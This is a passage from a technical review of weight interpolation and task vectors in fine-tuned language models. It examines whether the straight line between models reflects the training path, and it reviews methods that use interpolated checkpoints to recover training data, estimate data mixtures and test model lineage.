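A language model has billions of weights, and its loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose a model fine-tuned on maths picks up the answer format within a few dozen updates but takes thousands more to get better at algebra. An early checkpoint would use the new format but be no better at algebra. The edited model at λ = 0.1 would have a tenth of the weight changes for both, which might not be enough to change its behaviour in either respect.

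### What a low-loss line establishes

Researchers call two models linearly mode connected if the loss doesn't rise much anywhere on the straight line between them. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the usual definition. For models A and B with about the same loss L, the barrier is

the largest value of L((1 − λ)A + λB) for λ from 0 to 1, minus ½(L(A) + L(B))

and the models are connected if the barrier is close to zero. A base model and its fine-tuned version have quite different losses on the new task, so for them people usually look for a point on the line that does worse than both ends.

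This definition doesn't involve a training run, and Kiss and colleagues even use it for models that no run connects. They trained 100 small image classifiers from different random starting weights and grouped them into pairs. The order of the units inside a network is arbitrary, so they reordered the units of one model in each pair to line up with the other's. In wide networks, this can make two separately trained models linearly connected. With the widest networks in their main comparison, moving a tenth of the way from one model towards its partner raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. The models between A and B were good even though neither A nor B had passed through them during training.

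Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced plots of the loss along such lines in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014), as a simple way to look at a loss with far too many dimensions to draw. They described the real training path as "complicated and high-dimensional" and did not offer the line as a picture of it. For networks that classified handwritten digits, the loss fell steadily along the line from the initial weights to the final ones, and they took this as a sign that such networks are fairly easy to train.

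Jonathan Frankle repeated the test on larger image models in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020). The loss stayed high along most of the line and dropped only near the trained model. When he started the line from a checkpoint saved early in training, a barrier appeared between that checkpoint and the final weights. Training had still reached the final weights from that checkpoint, so a barrier on the straight line doesn't necessarily block the path that training takes.

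*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) further weakened the case that the straight line reflects the training path. Changing the data, architecture or optimiser could stop the loss from falling steadily along the line. When the loss did fall steadily, it also did so on lines to the trained network from random starting weights that had not produced it. The steady fall on those lines can't reflect a training path, because no training run connected their two ends.

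In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) varied the starting weights, data, optimiser and architecture of image classifiers. They found no reliable relationship between the shape of the loss along each line and the accuracy of the trained network. Starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet removed barriers and raised accuracy, while training on less data removed or lowered barriers but reduced accuracy. The distance between the initial and final weights didn't reliably predict whether there was a barrier.

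Some of Vlaar and Frankle's runs did have a barrier. When they trained from the weights at its highest point, the new networks learned faster and ended up more accurate than the originals. So a model on the line can perform badly and still be a good starting point for training, much like the damaged OLMo 2 edit.

Their plots show the exact loss along the line, and plotting one block of layers at a time shows which blocks are sensitive to changes in their weights. The finding about pre-training is the most relevant to task arithmetic. Because fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model, we should expect the loss to change smoothly along the line whether or not the training path was straight.

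Researchers still sometimes treat the straight line between two models as the training path. *PEFT-Arena* (2026), a comparison of methods that fine-tune only a small number of weights, uses interpolation as a "pathwise" test of whether training went too far. If a model at λ = 0.7 keeps the gains on the new task and forgets less of everything else, that model is useful, and anyone with the two endpoints can make it. But this doesn't show that training passed through a similar model, or that stopping early would have found one. The study follows a straight line for methods that add a change to the weights and a curve of partial rotations for one that rotates them, so even the natural way to interpolate depends on how the method represents its changes.

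### A smooth line and a broken one

Baumann and colleagues tested interpolation in two different situations. In the first, they fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 99,000 maths questions with worked answers. They saved 15 checkpoints between update 50 and update 20,000. For each checkpoint, they tested four models along the straight line between its weights and the starting weights, using GSM8K's school maths problems. Accuracy varied smoothly along the lines, without a pronounced dip.

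The test was meant to check whether λ can control the strength of an edit, even after a long run, and the result supports this. It is only weak evidence about whether the training path was straight, because accuracy can vary smoothly along 15 lines that point in different directions. If the path had been straight, all 15 lines would have overlapped, and only a comparison of the checkpoints' weights could establish that.

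The second test used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and Qwen2.5-Coder, its descendant for programming. The Coder models had trained on about 5.5 trillion further tokens (short pieces of text), which is closer to a second pre-training than to ordinary fine-tuning. Baumann and colleagues measured programming with MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and general ability with the average of four other benchmarks. At all three sizes they tried (1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights), models between the two endpoints did worse than both on programming and on general ability. These are the scores they give for the largest size:

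| Model | Python problems | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (λ = 0) | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| λ = 0.4 | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (λ = 1) | 68.8% | 65.1% |

It would be very surprising if the model had solved only 18% of these problems for a long stretch of training on trillions of tokens, much of it code. The original checkpoints would show whether it did, but the comparison used only the two released models. The result is still good evidence that the straight line misrepresents that training run.

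The two tests differ in data, length and training settings as well as in model, so they don't show at what point interpolation starts to fail. They do suggest that, for a particular pair of models, a deep dip is a reason to reject the claim that the line approximates the training path, unless real checkpoints have the same dip, while a smooth line doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

### Measuring the distance from the line

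A direct test needs real checkpoints. Let d be the difference between a checkpoint and the base weights. The nearest point on the line has the scaling coefficient

s = (d · τ) / (τ · τ)

and the distance from the checkpoint to that point, relative to the length of the task vector, is

‖d − sτ‖ / ‖τ‖

For the two-weight checkpoint, these come to 0.75 and 0.25. A third useful number is the cosine similarity c between d and τ, because a checkpoint's distance from the line is √(1 − c²) times its distance from the base. Even with a cosine of 0.95, the two-weight checkpoint's distance from the line is 32% of its distance from the base.

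Published measurements of this kind are scarce for fine-tuned language models. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes summarising how much a training run winds by averaging the cosine similarity between every pair of saved checkpoints. The result depends heavily on the choice of origin. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights by a small fraction of their size, so cosines between full sets of weights would be close to 1 for almost any path. Measuring from the base weights avoids this problem, but the average still does not measure how fast the weights move along the path.

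For image models, Crisostomi found that the cosine similarity between early and later task vectors was at least 0.6, which gives a rough limit on how far training strayed from a straight line. At a cosine of 0.6, the first-epoch checkpoint would lie off the line between the base model and the tenth-epoch checkpoint by 80% of its distance from the base. That is the worst case, and the actual deviations may have been smaller, but a minimum of 0.6 is far too low to show that the path was straight.

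### Reinforcement learning runs

The best evidence for nearly straight paths comes from reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers to maths or programming problems, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reported that one dominant pattern of change in each weight matrix grew linearly during such runs, and used early checkpoints to predict the final update.

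Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, then tested individual weights. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value during training and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. A weight that changed at a constant rate would have an R² of 1. If every weight did, the training path would be straight and λ would equal the fraction of the run completed, so R² tests almost directly whether training follows the straight line between the two models.

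In the main reinforcement learning run, the scores clustered around 0.8, and over 70% of weights scored above 0.7. The pattern held across 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights and three training algorithms. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written example answers, produced scores centred on only about 0.4 for the same base model. This casts some doubt on how Huang and colleagues treat the mixing coefficient as training progress, because they study models fine-tuned on datasets.

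An R² of 0.7 is also a lenient standard. In the two-weight example, y falls as e^(−t). A straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.74 from time 0 to time 5, so y would pass. Yet y covers 92% of its distance in the first half of the run, while a weight that changed linearly would cover 50%. A low score is ambiguous, since it can come from a bend in the path, uneven speed along a straight path, or noise in a weight that hardly moved.

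Wang and colleagues attribute the linearity to noise in the training signal. A whole answer gets one reward, so good steps in a failed answer are discouraged along with bad ones. Over many answers, the erratic parts of the updates average out, leaving a steady drift towards common successful patterns. The linearity persisted with a tenfold higher learning rate, with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, and when training started from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, so none of these factors seems to be the main cause.

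They also added artificial noise to supervised fine-tuning. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, but fell again when they added too much. This supports the explanation, but 0.58 is well below the reinforcement learning scores, so this kind of noise is probably only part of the cause. Their mathematical argument doesn't explain the rest, because it assumes the network is already almost linear around its starting weights.

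In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saved a checkpoint after each of 500 training steps. They describe the path through the full set of weights as curved. But when they kept only the dominant direction of change in each weight matrix, the distance moved along it grew almost linearly, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. Models rebuilt from these directions alone kept nearly all of the improvement in maths.

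The part of the route that matters for accuracy can be nearly straight even if the whole route isn't. The rest is still sizable. In one matrix that Wei and colleagues present as typical, the dominant direction accounted for 81.4% of the variation within the five largest directions. Because variation is measured as squared distance, the remaining 18.6% means that checkpoints were typically off the main direction by about 43% of their distance from the start. Wei and colleagues regard this remainder as mostly noise. The main direction may be enough for someone who only wants accurate models, but a method that depends on a checkpoint's gradients or exact weights could be sensitive to the remainder.

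Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, dispute that the training path is linear. They fitted straight lines to the dominant patterns in the first ten checkpoints of a run and used them to predict the next five. The lines predicted more than half of the updates poorly, and some predictions had an R² below −0.5, which is much worse than guessing the average.

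Training can be linear over hundreds of steps even if predictions of the next few are poor, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. A line fitted to a whole run can't score below zero on that run, but a forecast of new checkpoints can. Over a window as short as five checkpoints, a weight may change so little that noise dominates the score. Wei and colleagues also use one fixed direction for the whole observed period, whereas methods that recompute the dominant pattern at each checkpoint allow the direction to change.

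Many language models go through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. *GRRR* (2026), a study of how these stages change weight matrices, separates out the part of each update that rotates a matrix's main directions. The rotations from reinforcement learning were nearly perpendicular to those from the supervised stage before it. If this held for the whole update and both stages moved the weights equally far, the training path would turn a right-angled corner, and the checkpoint at the corner would lie half a task vector's length from the straight line. If the second stage moved the weights a tenth as far as the first, that distance would shrink to about a tenth of the task vector's length. In both cases, the model at λ = 0.5 would contain half of each stage's update, although in the real run the second stage began only after the first was complete.

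### Extending the line beyond the last checkpoint

If a training run follows a straight line, its later checkpoints should be predictable from earlier ones. The simplest method is to apply an early checkpoint's task vector with λ above 1. When Wang and colleagues did this with a checkpoint from step 300, accuracy on competition maths peaked at about λ = 3, the prediction for step 900, and then declined. They got better results by alternating between real and predicted steps. With 20 real steps for every 100 predicted ones, the model needed 180 real steps to reach an accuracy that ordinary training reached after 1,100.

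Wei and colleagues instead extended the fitted line in each matrix's dominant direction. This table gives accuracy on MATH's competition problems for three Qwen models. The last four columns are predictions, labelled by the number of real steps behind them:

| Model | Base | Real run, step 500 | Step 500, from 75 | Step 1,000, from 50 | Step 1,000, from 75 | Step 1,000, from 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
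| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 78.3 | 73.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 22.7 | 50.4 | 85.6 |

The predictions for step 500 are impressive, given that they used 15% of the training, but those for step 1,000 are erratic. The 8-billion-weight model performs far below its base when the prediction uses 50 or 75 observed steps, but recovers with 125. The 4-billion-weight model gets worse as the number of observed steps rises. In these results, all three models had passed their peak by step 1,000, although the abstract gives predicting that step from the first 50 as an example of continued improvement.

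Accuracy is too coarse a measure to show where a model lies on the training path, as was also the case with Ilharco and colleagues' merged checkpoints. Predicted accuracy for the smallest model rose only from 70.0% at step 200 to 71.6% at step 500, so a predicted checkpoint could be off by hundreds of steps and still match the real model's accuracy.

### What counts as halfway trained

So far, the real checkpoint has been the standard for judging an interpolated model, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run is not always what people mean by a half-trained model. As the theory of gradient steps showed, halving the task vector, halving the learning rate and halving the number of steps give three different results. A checkpoint from the middle of a run also misses the final phase of training, when developers usually lower the learning rate, which lets the model settle.

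Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, measured the difference in pre-training. They trained one model to completion on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion. They compared these with checkpoints at the same token counts from a run of 160 billion. After giving all four the same short fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, they tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH. The last two columns give the percentage of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts:

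| Model | Language benchmarks (before fine-tuning) | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed run, 20 billion tokens | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| Completed run, 40 billion tokens | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

On the language benchmarks the gap is only about a third of a point, but on the easiest maths problems the 40-billion-token checkpoint solved about half as many as the completed run. All of these models are poor at maths, solving no more than 3.4% of problems with a single attempt at each, so the exact sizes of the gaps deserve some caution. But the completed runs were ahead on every measure. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the missing learning-rate decay and to differences in how often the data repeats.

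The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) shows the effect of learning-rate decay in particular. The developers branched off from the main pre-training run of a model with eight billion weights at three points and lowered the learning rate on each branch. Benchmark scores rose rapidly on every branch once the decay began. The model had already learned most of what it needed by those points, but the main run's checkpoints scored lower than the model could after a short decay phase.

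Fine-tuning runs often lower the learning rate gradually, as Baumann and colleagues did in their long maths run. A checkpoint from step 10,000 shows what the model was like at that point, with the schedule still unfinished. To find out what half as much data would have produced, a researcher needs a separate run with its own complete schedule. The edited model at λ = 0.5 could be closer to either of these models, and finding out would require both.

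## Interpolated checkpoints used to recover training data

Outsiders who have only a fine-tuned model and its base model may want to identify the fine-tuning data, for instance to check whether it included benchmark questions or to judge which abilities further fine-tuning might damage.

The weights before and after fine-tuning contain some evidence about the training data. At least under plain gradient descent, τ is a scaled sum of the run's negative gradients, so a text is a plausible candidate if training on it would push the model along τ. But a text's gradient changes as the weights move, and the weights from the middle of the run are usually missing. Two groups of researchers have instead used models on the straight line between the initial and final weights, one to find useful texts and the other to estimate the proportions of a training mixture.

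### Finding substitute texts

Morris and colleagues looked for texts in a public corpus that would train the base model about as well as the real data had, whether or not they were the same texts. Their objective is to choose a batch B that maximises

Σ_j Σ_{x in B} −∇ℓ(x; θ_j) · (θ_ft − θ_j)

where ℓ(x; θ_j) is the loss on text x at the j-th synthetic checkpoint. The paper omits the minus sign, which would favour texts that push the model the wrong way, and misplaces the brackets in its formula for the checkpoints. Both look like slips in the write-up.

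Because the synthetic checkpoints lie on a straight line, the remaining change θ_ft − θ_j is always a shortened copy of τ. The checkpoints therefore share one target direction and differ only in the gradients they supply and in their influence, which is greatest for those near the base.

Taken literally, the formula can be maximised by scoring each text separately and keeping the best. Morris and colleagues tried this and it worked badly, probably because the highest-scoring texts were too similar. Their own method, SELECT, adds one text at a time, aiming for a total gradient that points along τ. Suppose τ is (1, 1) and three texts would push the weights by (3, 1), (3, 0.9) and (0, 2). Their separate scores are 4, 3.9 and 2, so keeping the best two gives a total push of (6, 1.9). The first and third texts add up to (3, 3), which points exactly along τ.

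Classification examples also need labels, which public text lacks, so SELECT uses the fine-tuned model's predictions as labels. To save computation, it takes gradients only for the model's last layer and compresses each one to 4,096 numbers.

In the main experiments, the authors fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on 10,000 examples of a classification task. They then selected 1,000 texts from 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on the selection. The table gives its accuracy on the original task:

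| Training data | AG News (4 topics) | DBPedia (14 categories) | IMDB (film reviews, 2 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random passages | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| 1,000 passages with the best separate scores | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 passages from SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| The real 10,000 examples | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

The gain over random selection is large on the two topic tasks, given that none of the passages came from the real training set. The gain is smaller on film reviews, where the result is still far below the result with the real data.

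SELECT was also tested on two Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on general web text. For the three-billion-weight model, training on SELECT's choices gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random texts and 2.01 for the real data. For the one-billion-weight model, SELECT reached 2.61, but choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity, which needs neither gradients nor checkpoints, reached 2.63.

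The selected texts are useful substitutes for the real data, but they don't closely resemble it. Morris and colleagues used a language model's representations of meaning to measure the distance between the two sets of texts. On AG News, the distance was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for SELECT's. Choosing passages by lowest perplexity gave a distance of 1.06, but the resulting classifier was only 63% accurate. Replacing a selection entirely with real training examples reduced the distance to 0.685.

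The researchers also mixed real training examples into the candidate texts. Accuracy and resemblance improved as the share of real examples rose from about 10% to about 90%. The paper suggests that an outsider might be able to locate leaked training data this way, but a random selection would also contain more real examples as their share rose.

None of these experiments tests how much the interpolation helps. The authors varied the number of selected texts, the source of the candidates, the size of the compressed gradients and the optimiser, but did not compare gradients from the synthetic checkpoints with gradients from the base model alone. They also did not use real checkpoints, although they trained the models themselves and could have saved some. SELECT's advantage over separate scoring comes from the way it combines texts.

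The optimiser comparison supports the idea that gradients should add up to τ. With the one-billion-parameter Llama model, selection worked best when the original run had used plain gradient descent, the case in which the task vector is a scaled sum of gradients. Perplexity was 1.97 to 2.12 for plain gradient descent, 2.15 to 2.38 for Adam and 2.44 to 2.73 for AdamW.

### Estimating a training mixture

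Huang and colleagues estimate what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several known domains. Their method, WARP, is based on the Mimic Score, which measures how far an example's gradient would push a model towards a chosen reference model.

Huang, Bilkhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights*, introduced the score as a way to ignore bad examples during training, and briefly tested whether it could identify a reference model's data. They trained CLIP reference models on filtered parts of a large pool of captioned images. They then trained a new model on the whole pool and scored each example by how much it pushed the new model's last-layer weights towards the reference model's. For the best filter, 42.6% of the top-scoring examples had been in the reference model's training set, compared with 28.4% of a random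 selection. The checkpoints were real rather than interpolated, but they came from the new model's training run, so the scores were still not computed along the path that produced the reference model.

WARP does without a new training run. It takes the base model, the fine-tuned model and a small set of labelled probing examples from the source of the fine-tuning data, and proceeds as follows:

1. Construct 15 evenly spaced pseudo-checkpoints between the base and fine-tuned weights.
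2. At each pseudo-checkpoint, compute the gradient g of the loss on every probing example. Let v be the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the pseudo-checkpoint. The example's score is (−g · v) / ‖v‖, the length of its push in the direction of the fine-tuned model.
3. Rescale the scores at each pseudo-checkpoint so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
4. Average the rescaled scores within each domain. With four domains, this gives a table of four rows and 15 columns, which Huang and colleagues call a geometric footprint.
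5. Convert the footprint into estimated proportions with one of two readouts.

The untrained readout averages each row and applies a softmax, which turns the averages into positive shares that add up to 1. The softmax divides each average by a temperature setting, raises e to the result, and divides each of these powers by their sum. Averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 0.1, but 37%, 33% and 30% at a temperature of 1. Huang and colleagues call the readout parameter-free, but the estimate depends heavily on the temperature.

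The trained readout is a small neural network that takes the whole footprint as input, so it can weight pseudo-checkpoints differently. It is trained on other models that the researcher has fine-tuned on known mixtures. An outsider would have to produce those models before using it.

### The experiment

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT, a Google text model from 2018, and GPT-2 Small. They used four datasets:

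- SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- AG News sorts news stories into four topics.
- Yelp sorts reviews by their five star ratings.
- Yahoo sorts questions into ten topics.

For each dataset, they sampled 40 mixtures, drew 5,000 training examples from each mixture, and fine-tuned both models for nine epochs. The probing set had 2,500 examples, divided equally among the domains. They trained the readout on 32 of the 40 models and tested it on the other eight, repeating this until every model had been tested.

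The "domains" are the classes of each dataset, which probably makes the problem easier. A classifier trained mostly on sports stories learns to favour the label "sports", so its weights may reveal how often each label occurred without revealing much about the texts. A developer's mixture of web pages, code and scientific papers has no such labels from which to infer its proportions.

The error measure is the average absolute difference between the true and estimated shares. If the true shares are 50%, 30% and 20% and the estimates are 60%, 25% and 15%, the error is about 0.067. Two of the baselines ignore the model altogether, guessing either a random mixture or equal shares. The third, membership inference, tries to identify individual training examples. It looks for probing examples whose loss fell by more than some threshold between the base and fine-tuned models, and then compares the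 rates across domains. These are the errors averaged over the four datasets:

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| Untrained readout, real checkpoints | 0.214 | 0.154 |
| Untrained readout, spherical interpolation | 0.130 | 0.264 |
| Untrained readout, linear interpolation | 0.086 | 0.130 |
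| Untrained readout, TIES | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| Trained readout, real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| Trained readout, spherical interpolation | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| Trained readout, linear interpolation | 0.047 | 0.104 |
| Trained readout, TIES | 0.046 | 0.109 |

TIES and linear interpolation perform almost identically, as expected, because a single task vector has no sign conflicts for TIES to resolve. The poor results of spherical interpolation are harder to explain. It follows an arc instead of a line, but fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that the two paths should nearly coincide.

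The paper's text and table give different figures, but interpolation has lower error than real checkpoints in both. For the trained readout, the text gives errors of 0.048 with interpolation and 0.080 with real checkpoints on BERT, and 0.117 and 0.138 on GPT-2. The workshop abstract by Huang and colleagues also gives 0.048 and 0.117, so the figures in the text are probably left over from an earlier version. The text also reports that WARP's error was 35% lower than the strongest baseline's on BERT and 30% lower on GPT-2, whereas the table gives 27% and 26%.

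A different claim in the text is wrong according to the table. Huang and colleagues write that the untrained readout outperforms all the baselines, but on BERT its error of 0.086 is worse than the 0.063 of membership inference. The individual datasets also show that even the trained readout doesn't always win:

| Dataset | BERT: linear | BERT: real checkpoints | BERT: membership inference | GPT-2: linear | GPT-2: real checkpoints | GPT-2: membership inference |
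|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.151 | 0.214 |
| AG News | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.084 | 0.115 | 0.127 | 0.200 |
| Yelp | 0.022 | 0.048 | 0.064 | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.091 |
| Yahoo | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.059 |

Membership inference was more accurate than linear interpolation on two of the four datasets for each model. On Yahoo, GPT-2's error of 0.064 is hardly better than the 0.069 from assuming equal shares. Linear interpolation outperformed real checkpoints more consistently, with lower error in all eight comparisons.

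Huang and colleagues also varied the length of training for GPT-2 on AG News, using TIES. The trained readout's error was 0.130 after nine epochs, 0.147 after 12 and 0.124 after 18, so it did not rise steadily with longer training. The untrained readout's error rose from 0.175 to 0.183 and then 0.193. Assuming equal shares gives an error of 0.179, which is lower than the untrained readout's error in the two longer runs, although Huang and colleagues again write that this readout beat the baselines.

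### How interpolation can beat the real checkpoints

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of interpolation to its smoothness. Real fine-tuning uses small random batches and a changing learning rate, which add noise to the scores from one checkpoint to the next. Interpolating along a straight line removes this noise, so the readout has a cleaner pattern to learn from. They did not test this explanation, for instance by averaging neighbouring real checkpoints to see whether the error fell.

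A similar substitution has helped with images. *Towards Stable and Storage-efficient Dataset Distillation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compresses a large image collection into a few artificial images that can train a network. The usual method adjusts the artificial images until training on them follows a path recorded during training on the real data. The paper replaces the recorded path with a straighter one, because its constant direction is easier to imitate.

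Using interpolated checkpoints brought the data-recovery process close to its best accuracy 200 to 1,200 iterations sooner. The final accuracy was higher in six of nine comparisons, but mostly by small margins. With ten images per class on CIFAR-10, for instance, it rose from 65.3% to 66.0%. The interpolated paths often included two real checkpoints as waypoints, so many of them had three straight segments instead of one. The method benefits from the differences between the new path and the real one.

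For WARP, there is another possible explanation, which follows from the geometry of the line. As a model moves from the base to the fine-tuned weights, the loss on an example changes at the rate ∇ℓ · τ. Averaging over the whole line gives

average of (−∇ℓ · τ) = loss at the base − loss at the fine-tuned model

Dividing the left side by ‖τ‖ gives the example's average Mimic Score before rescaling. With enough pseudo-checkpoints, this average equals the fall in loss divided by a constant. The membership inference baseline uses the same fall in loss, which depends only on the two endpoints. The equation doesn't hold for scores on a real path, because the direction to the final model is generally not the direction of the next step. Real checkpoints may do worse partly because their scores don't add up to this informative quantity.

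This can't be the full explanation, because the equation no longer holds exactly after the rescaling in step 3, and the trained readout uses more than the average. But the whole footprint still depends only on the starting weights, the final weights and the probing examples, so two runs with the same starting and final weights would have identical footprints even if their intermediate weights differed.

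The difference is easy to see in the two-weight model with the loss ½(10x² + y²). Suppose the term in x comes from domain A and the term in y from domain B. The table compares the midpoint of the straight line with the real checkpoint that has the same y:

| Model | Direction to the final model | Score for domain A | Score for domain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the line (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.71, −0.71) | 3.54 | 0.35 |
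| Real checkpoint (0.001, 0.5) | (−0.002, −1.00) | 0.00 | 0.50 |

On the line, the direction is constant and domain A's score is always ten times domain B's, which matches the ratio of their total falls in loss, 5 and 0.5. On the real path, the direction has turned almost completely towards y, because the model has already learned nearly everything it can from domain A. The line is better for comparing the domains' contributions over the whole run, but it doesn't correctly show what the model was learning at that moment.

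The untrained readout gives some direct evidence that the pseudo-checkpoints were unlike the real ones. It applies the same fixed formula to both, so similar models should have led to similar estimates. On BERT, the error was 0.086 with linear interpolation and 0.214 with real checkpoints, which is worse than guessing a random mixture, so the footprints must have differed considerably. The trained readout is weaker evidence because it can learn to correct for quirks in whichever checkpoints it receives. Huang and colleagues had both kinds of checkpoint for the same runs but compared only the final estimates, not the weights or the footprints.

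### What a real path can add

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used a similar score on real checkpoints from 18 training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints per run. The results show what can be learned from checkpoints saved during training, but they may not carry over to fine-tuning because Pythia's checkpoints come from pre-training.

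Their score measures how much an update Δ reduces the squared distance to the final weights:

2Δ · (θ_final − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

The first term, much like the Mimic Score, rewards movement towards the final model, and the second penalises large steps. They then divided each update among the examples in its batch. Literary texts aligned more strongly with the direction to the final weights early in training, and texts about science and technology did so later. In the run they describe in most detail, almost no examples pushed the model away from its final weights during the first 70,000 of 143,000 steps, but 8% to 10% did near the end.

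Gradients also change along a straight line, so pseudo-checkpoints might show one domain overtaking another. But position on the line doesn't measure training time, so without the real checkpoints nobody could tell whether or when this happened during the run.

Even saved checkpoints only approximate the weights at the steps between them. Nishida and colleagues repeated three 1,000-step stretches of their smallest model's training, saving the weights at every step. Scores calculated from the original checkpoints correlated with the exact scores at 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late in the run. The early weights were changing too quickly for one checkpoint to represent the next thousand steps well.

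### Large models with several training stages

WARP's test models had a single fine-tuning stage and at most ten domains. Developers of large language models often continue pre-training on selected data, then fine-tune on example answers, then optimise for people's preferences. Huang and colleagues leave open whether linear interpolation would still be useful across stages with such different objectives, and how the footprint would behave with dozens of more complex domains.

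Applying this method to multi-stage training may be difficult. Each stage has its own loss, but every point on the line mixes changes from all the stages, so a researcher would have to decide which loss to use for the gradients at each pseudo-checkpoint. The line can also pass through badly damaged models when training has been long, as with Qwen2.5-Coder, where the interpolated models were worse than both endpoints. Damaged models might still yield a usable footprint, since a readout needs only a consistent relationship between scores and mixtures. But to train that readout, the researcher would have to repeat the whole sequence of stages on many known mixtures, which would take far more compute than fine-tuning BERT 32 times.

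## Comparing models' knowledge to test whether one was fine-tuned from another

Fine-tuning someone else's model can breach its licence, so an owner who suspects that a public model was fine-tuned from theirs needs a way to check. Public repositories often lack records of which models came from which. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, which hosts over a million, had no information about their ancestry.

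Shang and colleagues designed a test of whether one model (the child) was fine-tuned from another (the parent). A trusted examiner receives the weights of both models and the initial weights from which the parent was trained. The examiner then compares the models' knowledge, using an edited model as a record of what fine-tuning changed, so the test depends on the knowledge claim.

### The evolution model

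The edited model, which they call the evolution model, has the weights

θ_Δ = θ_0 + θ_P − θ_C

where θ_0 stands for the parent's initial weights, θ_P for the trained parent and θ_C for the child. The child's task vector is τ = θ_C − θ_P, so the formula is simply θ_0 − τ. (Shang and colleagues use the name "task vector" for the opposite difference, θ_P − θ_C.) The evolution model is therefore a full-strength negation, applied to the weights from which the parent started instead of to the parent itself.

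The evolution model, θ_0 − τ, is generally not a pseudo-checkpoint, meaning a point θ_P + λτ on the straight line from parent to child. The phrase "fine-tuning trajectory" in the paper's title makes the two easy to confuse. Like the task vector, the evolution model contains no information about the route fine-tuning took.

Rearranging the formula gives θ_C + θ_Δ = θ_P + θ_0, so the four models lie at the corners of a parallelogram, with the child opposite the evolution model and the parent opposite its initial weights. The evolution model is exactly as far from the initial weights as the child is from the parent.

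The central claim is an identity:

parent's knowledge = child's knowledge + evolution model's knowledge

"Knowledge" here means only what the parent learned from its own training data. The child keeps part of it, and fine-tuning alters or erases the rest. The evolution model is supposed to contain what changed. If a parent recognises 100 dog breeds and its child still recognises 80, the evolution model should account for the other 20.

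Subtracting the task vector from the parent's initial weights seems unlikely to produce a model that recognises those 20 breeds, because it would have to create that ability in a network that may never have had it. Even in pre-trained models, subtraction doesn't reliably undo forgetting. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on everyday images, and subtracting the task vector lowered it even more.

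### Turning knowledge into vectors

Shang and colleagues compare the parent, the child and the evolution model by running all three on the same probe inputs. An encoder, a small trained network, then compresses each model's responses into a single vector.

For image classifiers, the probes are a typical example of each class and examples on the boundaries between classes, where the parent assigns equal probability to two classes. Fine-tuning usually moves these boundaries, so the child's responses to the boundary examples should reflect what changed. The encoder turns each model's internal features into 128 numbers.

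For diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, the probes are 1,000 captioned photographs. The encoder reduces features from a late layer of the noise-removing network to 160 numbers.

For language models, the method uses written answers because a child may split text into different tokens from its parent, which makes the two models' internal activations hard to compare. Each model answers 50 prompts from each of six datasets, five times per prompt. The parent then processes all the answers, including those of the child and the evolution model, and the encoder compresses the resulting activations to 512 numbers.

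This is a loose sense of "knowledge", because nobody checks whether the answers are correct, and an answer with the wrong date may produce nearly the same activations as one with the right date. Two models with similar vectors behave alike on the probes but don't necessarily encode the same facts.

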